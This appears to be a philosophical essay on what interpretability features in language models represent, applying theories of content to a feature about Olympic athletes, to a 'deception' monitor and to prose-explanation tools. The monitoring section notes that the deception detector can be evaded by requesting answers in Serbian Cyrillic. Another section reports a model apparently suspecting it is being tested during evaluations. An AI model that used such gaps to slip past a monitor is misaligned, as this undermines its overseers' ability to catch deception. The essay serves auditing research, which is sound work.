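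A reader of the summary objected that the gloss can't be separated from the explanation, since deciding which correlations matter requires an interpretation of what the system is doing. Egan replied that scientists do use representational terms to describe what they want to explain, but their explanation needn't use those terms. This reply works fairly well for a language model's basic task, because we can describe next-token prediction entirely in terms of tokens and loss. It is harder to describe what an auditor is looking for without terms such as "deceive" or "believe".

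Egan is a realist about vehicles, but feature 4327 may not be a real vehicle. It is an entry in a dictionary that researchers fitted after training, and if it doesn't correspond to anything with its own role in the model, the gloss has nothing to describe. Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without treating one level as the real one, and different ways of dividing a network may likewise suit different purposes. On this view, the choice of vehicle also depends partly on the researcher's aims, although a useful division must still support successful predictions and interventions.

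*Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman, 2024) agrees that a state may have no single content but argues that its contents are real. A teleosemantic theory often gives a state several candidate contents, which Bergman calls its indeterminacy profile. The frog's state has both "there is a speck flitting by" and "there is an insect flitting by". Both conditions held when the state helped the frog's ancestors, so each is a standard that the present state can meet or fail to meet. Error therefore comes in degrees, and a state can be wrong in one respect but not another, as when a frog snaps at a pellet and is right that a speck is flitting by but wrong that it is an insect.

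Suppose feature 4327 has three candidate contents: "a competitor", "an Olympic athlete", and "an Olympic athlete in a rendering that the later layers can use". An English report about an Olympic swimmer fits all three. In the worked example, the same report in Serbian Cyrillic fits the first two, a report about a chess champion fits only the first, and a meaningless string of tokens that happens to activate the feature fits none. Ranking the inputs this way seems more informative than calling each one "correct" or an "error".

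Bergman also discusses a problem from Martínez that resembles the Serbian case. A speck may move so fast that the frog could never catch it. No past success involved such a speck, so several rules for what the frog's state represents fit all the successes and differ only for specks this fast. Text in Serbian Cyrillic may be a similar case for a feature that has never helped the model with such text. Like Artiga, Bergman doesn't think teleosemanticists must explain on their own why artificial rules don't count.

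Even if contents are often indeterminate, scientists usually name only one. Bergman explains this partly with an idea from Egan, that a single content is a convenient way to refer to a more complicated set of facts and that people choose it to suit their purposes. Unlike Egan, he thinks the full profile constrains the choice independently of anyone's interests.

A realist can reply that error requires determinate content, as Egan herself accepts. If a theory doesn't determine when a state is accurate, it can't show that any occurrence of the state is a misrepresentation. Calling a firing wrong in one respect and right in another may seem to avoid the question of whether the model made a mistake. Bergman considers a related objection, that representations are correct when they are true and that truth doesn't come in degrees. He answers that correctness may be something other than truth.

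Realists have also tried to find the determinacy that Egan thinks is missing. A commenter on Gualtiero's blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* argues that the best causal explanation of why a visual system evolved involves whole objects, not their undetached parts. Anyone who denies that some explanations are more natural than others would have to deny it throughout science. This argument works well against very artificial contents, but as another commenter, Kenneth Aizawa, points out, it is less help in choosing between "food" and "small, dark, moving thing".

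Heemskerk (2025) gives a more modest reply in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepting Egan's conditions for content to belong to a scientific explanation but arguing that a 2017 study of face recognition by Chang and Tsao meets them. In that study, content depends on what the system can discriminate and decode, regardless of what the researchers find convenient, and it needs to be only as determinate as the explanation requires. Heemskerk also requires that a change in content affect what the system does or how it does it.

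By this standard, we would need to choose between "Olympic athletes" and "Olympic athletes or chess champions" only if the difference affects the model's predictions. A feature can still clearly misfire when its content is not fully determinate, because firing on something that none of the remaining candidate contents covers is a mistake.

### Concepts without a word

The candidates so far are all easy to express in English. Egan notes that scientists take the contents they assign from the categories of public language, but a network trained to predict text may have found other categories. For example, the two labels for feature 4327, "Olympic athletes" and "Olympic athletes and comebacks", suggest that it might respond to competitors whom a text presents as having overcome a setback. That description fits a visually impaired skier but not an ordinary swimming heat.

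English has no single word for this category, but a longer phrase describes it well enough. We could test the phrase with stories about singers who return after an illness and athletes who win without difficulty. If the phrase fits the feature's responses, many apparent errors under the label "Olympic athletes" weren't errors, and that label was only the nearest familiar one.

Some categories may have no description that a person could use. A sign of this would be a feature that responds consistently to new texts and their translations and has consistent effects, even though no description predicts its activity well. Researchers could still make a use claim about the feature and use examples to state a response claim. Whether the feature has content depends on the theory of content. For a realist, it may represent something that we can't express. Bergman's candidate contents also exist whether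 or not anyone has words for them. On Egan's view, the feature would be a real vehicle but would have no such content until someone gave it a gloss.

### Monitoring a feature labelled "deception"

Karne's example of an auditor who relies on a feature labelled "deception" shows why the three claims matter in practice. Suppose that 1 percent of a model's answers are deceptive in every language. In English, the feature misses 10 percent of deceptive answers, and in Serbian Cyrillic it misses 60 percent. It also fires on 1 percent of honest answers in both. These figures are invented. By Bayes' theorem, if the feature stays silent, the probability that the answer is deceptive is

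Pr(deceptive | silent) = (0.01 × miss rate) / (0.01 × miss rate + 0.99 × 0.99)

This gives about 1 in 1,000 for English and about 1 in 160 for Serbian Cyrillic, so the absence of a flag is much weaker evidence of honesty in Cyrillic. If answers in Serbian Cyrillic are rare, an average over all languages would hide this difference, and someone could avoid the monitor by asking for answers in that script. A response claim for a monitor should give the miss rate for the worst rendering tested and list the renderings that weren't tested.

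The auditor could set a lower threshold on the feature's score for Serbian Cyrillic. This would catch more deceptive answers if the score rises on the missed ones, but it would also cause more false alarms. If the score doesn't rise, the auditor needs another detector.

A feature labelled "deception" might fire on a novel about a con artist, on a user's attempt to deceive the model, or on the model's own false statements. A labelling model that sees ten passages about fraud could give the same label in all three cases. To use the feature to raise an alarm about the model's lies, an auditor needs evidence that it fires when the model lies, which passages about liars don't provide.

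An auditor who wants to use a feature as an alarm for deception needs only a reliable response claim. Switching the feature off to suppress deception also requires a use claim, because the feature may respond to deception without contributing to it. Reporting that the model knew its statement was false requires a content claim. Williams and colleagues list as open questions what lying and deception are, and whether the most advanced models have the mental states that lying requires. An auditor can check how often a feature accompanies false statements before these questions are settled, but that alone doesn't show that the model lied.

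### Tools that describe activity in prose

Some newer tools replace short labels with whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation vector h into a written explanation z. The other, the reconstructor R, tries to recover the vector from the explanation alone. Training reduces the error

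‖h − R(z)‖²

The explanations accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the vectors. As Anthropic explains in its summary of the work, researchers don't know what thoughts an activation encodes, so they can't check an explanation directly. Instead, they judge it by how well the activation can be reconstructed from it.

This standard has its own disjunction problem, because training does not favour a true explanation over a false one that leads to an equally good reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that explanations often contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer's explanation may include a king who does not appear in the text. The theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true.

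Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested both response and use. Explanations described the model as suspecting a test more often during evaluations than when it was serving real users, and less often when the researchers made the evaluation more realistic. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, converted that edit into a direction, and added the direction to the model's activity. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. Neither result directly shows what the model believes, and the researchers say they have no ground truth for its suspicions.

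Karne points out that a prose explanation, like a short label, may be accurate on the inputs behind it and fail on others. Researchers could apply a verbalizer to the Latin and Cyrillic versions of the same Serbian sentence. If an athlete appeared only in its description of the Latin version, the model might have failed to represent the athlete in Cyrillic. But the verbalizer is itself a copy of a language model, and might be worse at describing activity from rare text. A classifier trained on the raw activity would help distinguish these two possibilities.

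Demand for such tools is growing because models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Some of Anthropic's working monitors already use tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

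These explanations can still be very useful for suggesting what to investigate. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian, the explanations suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then searched the training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.
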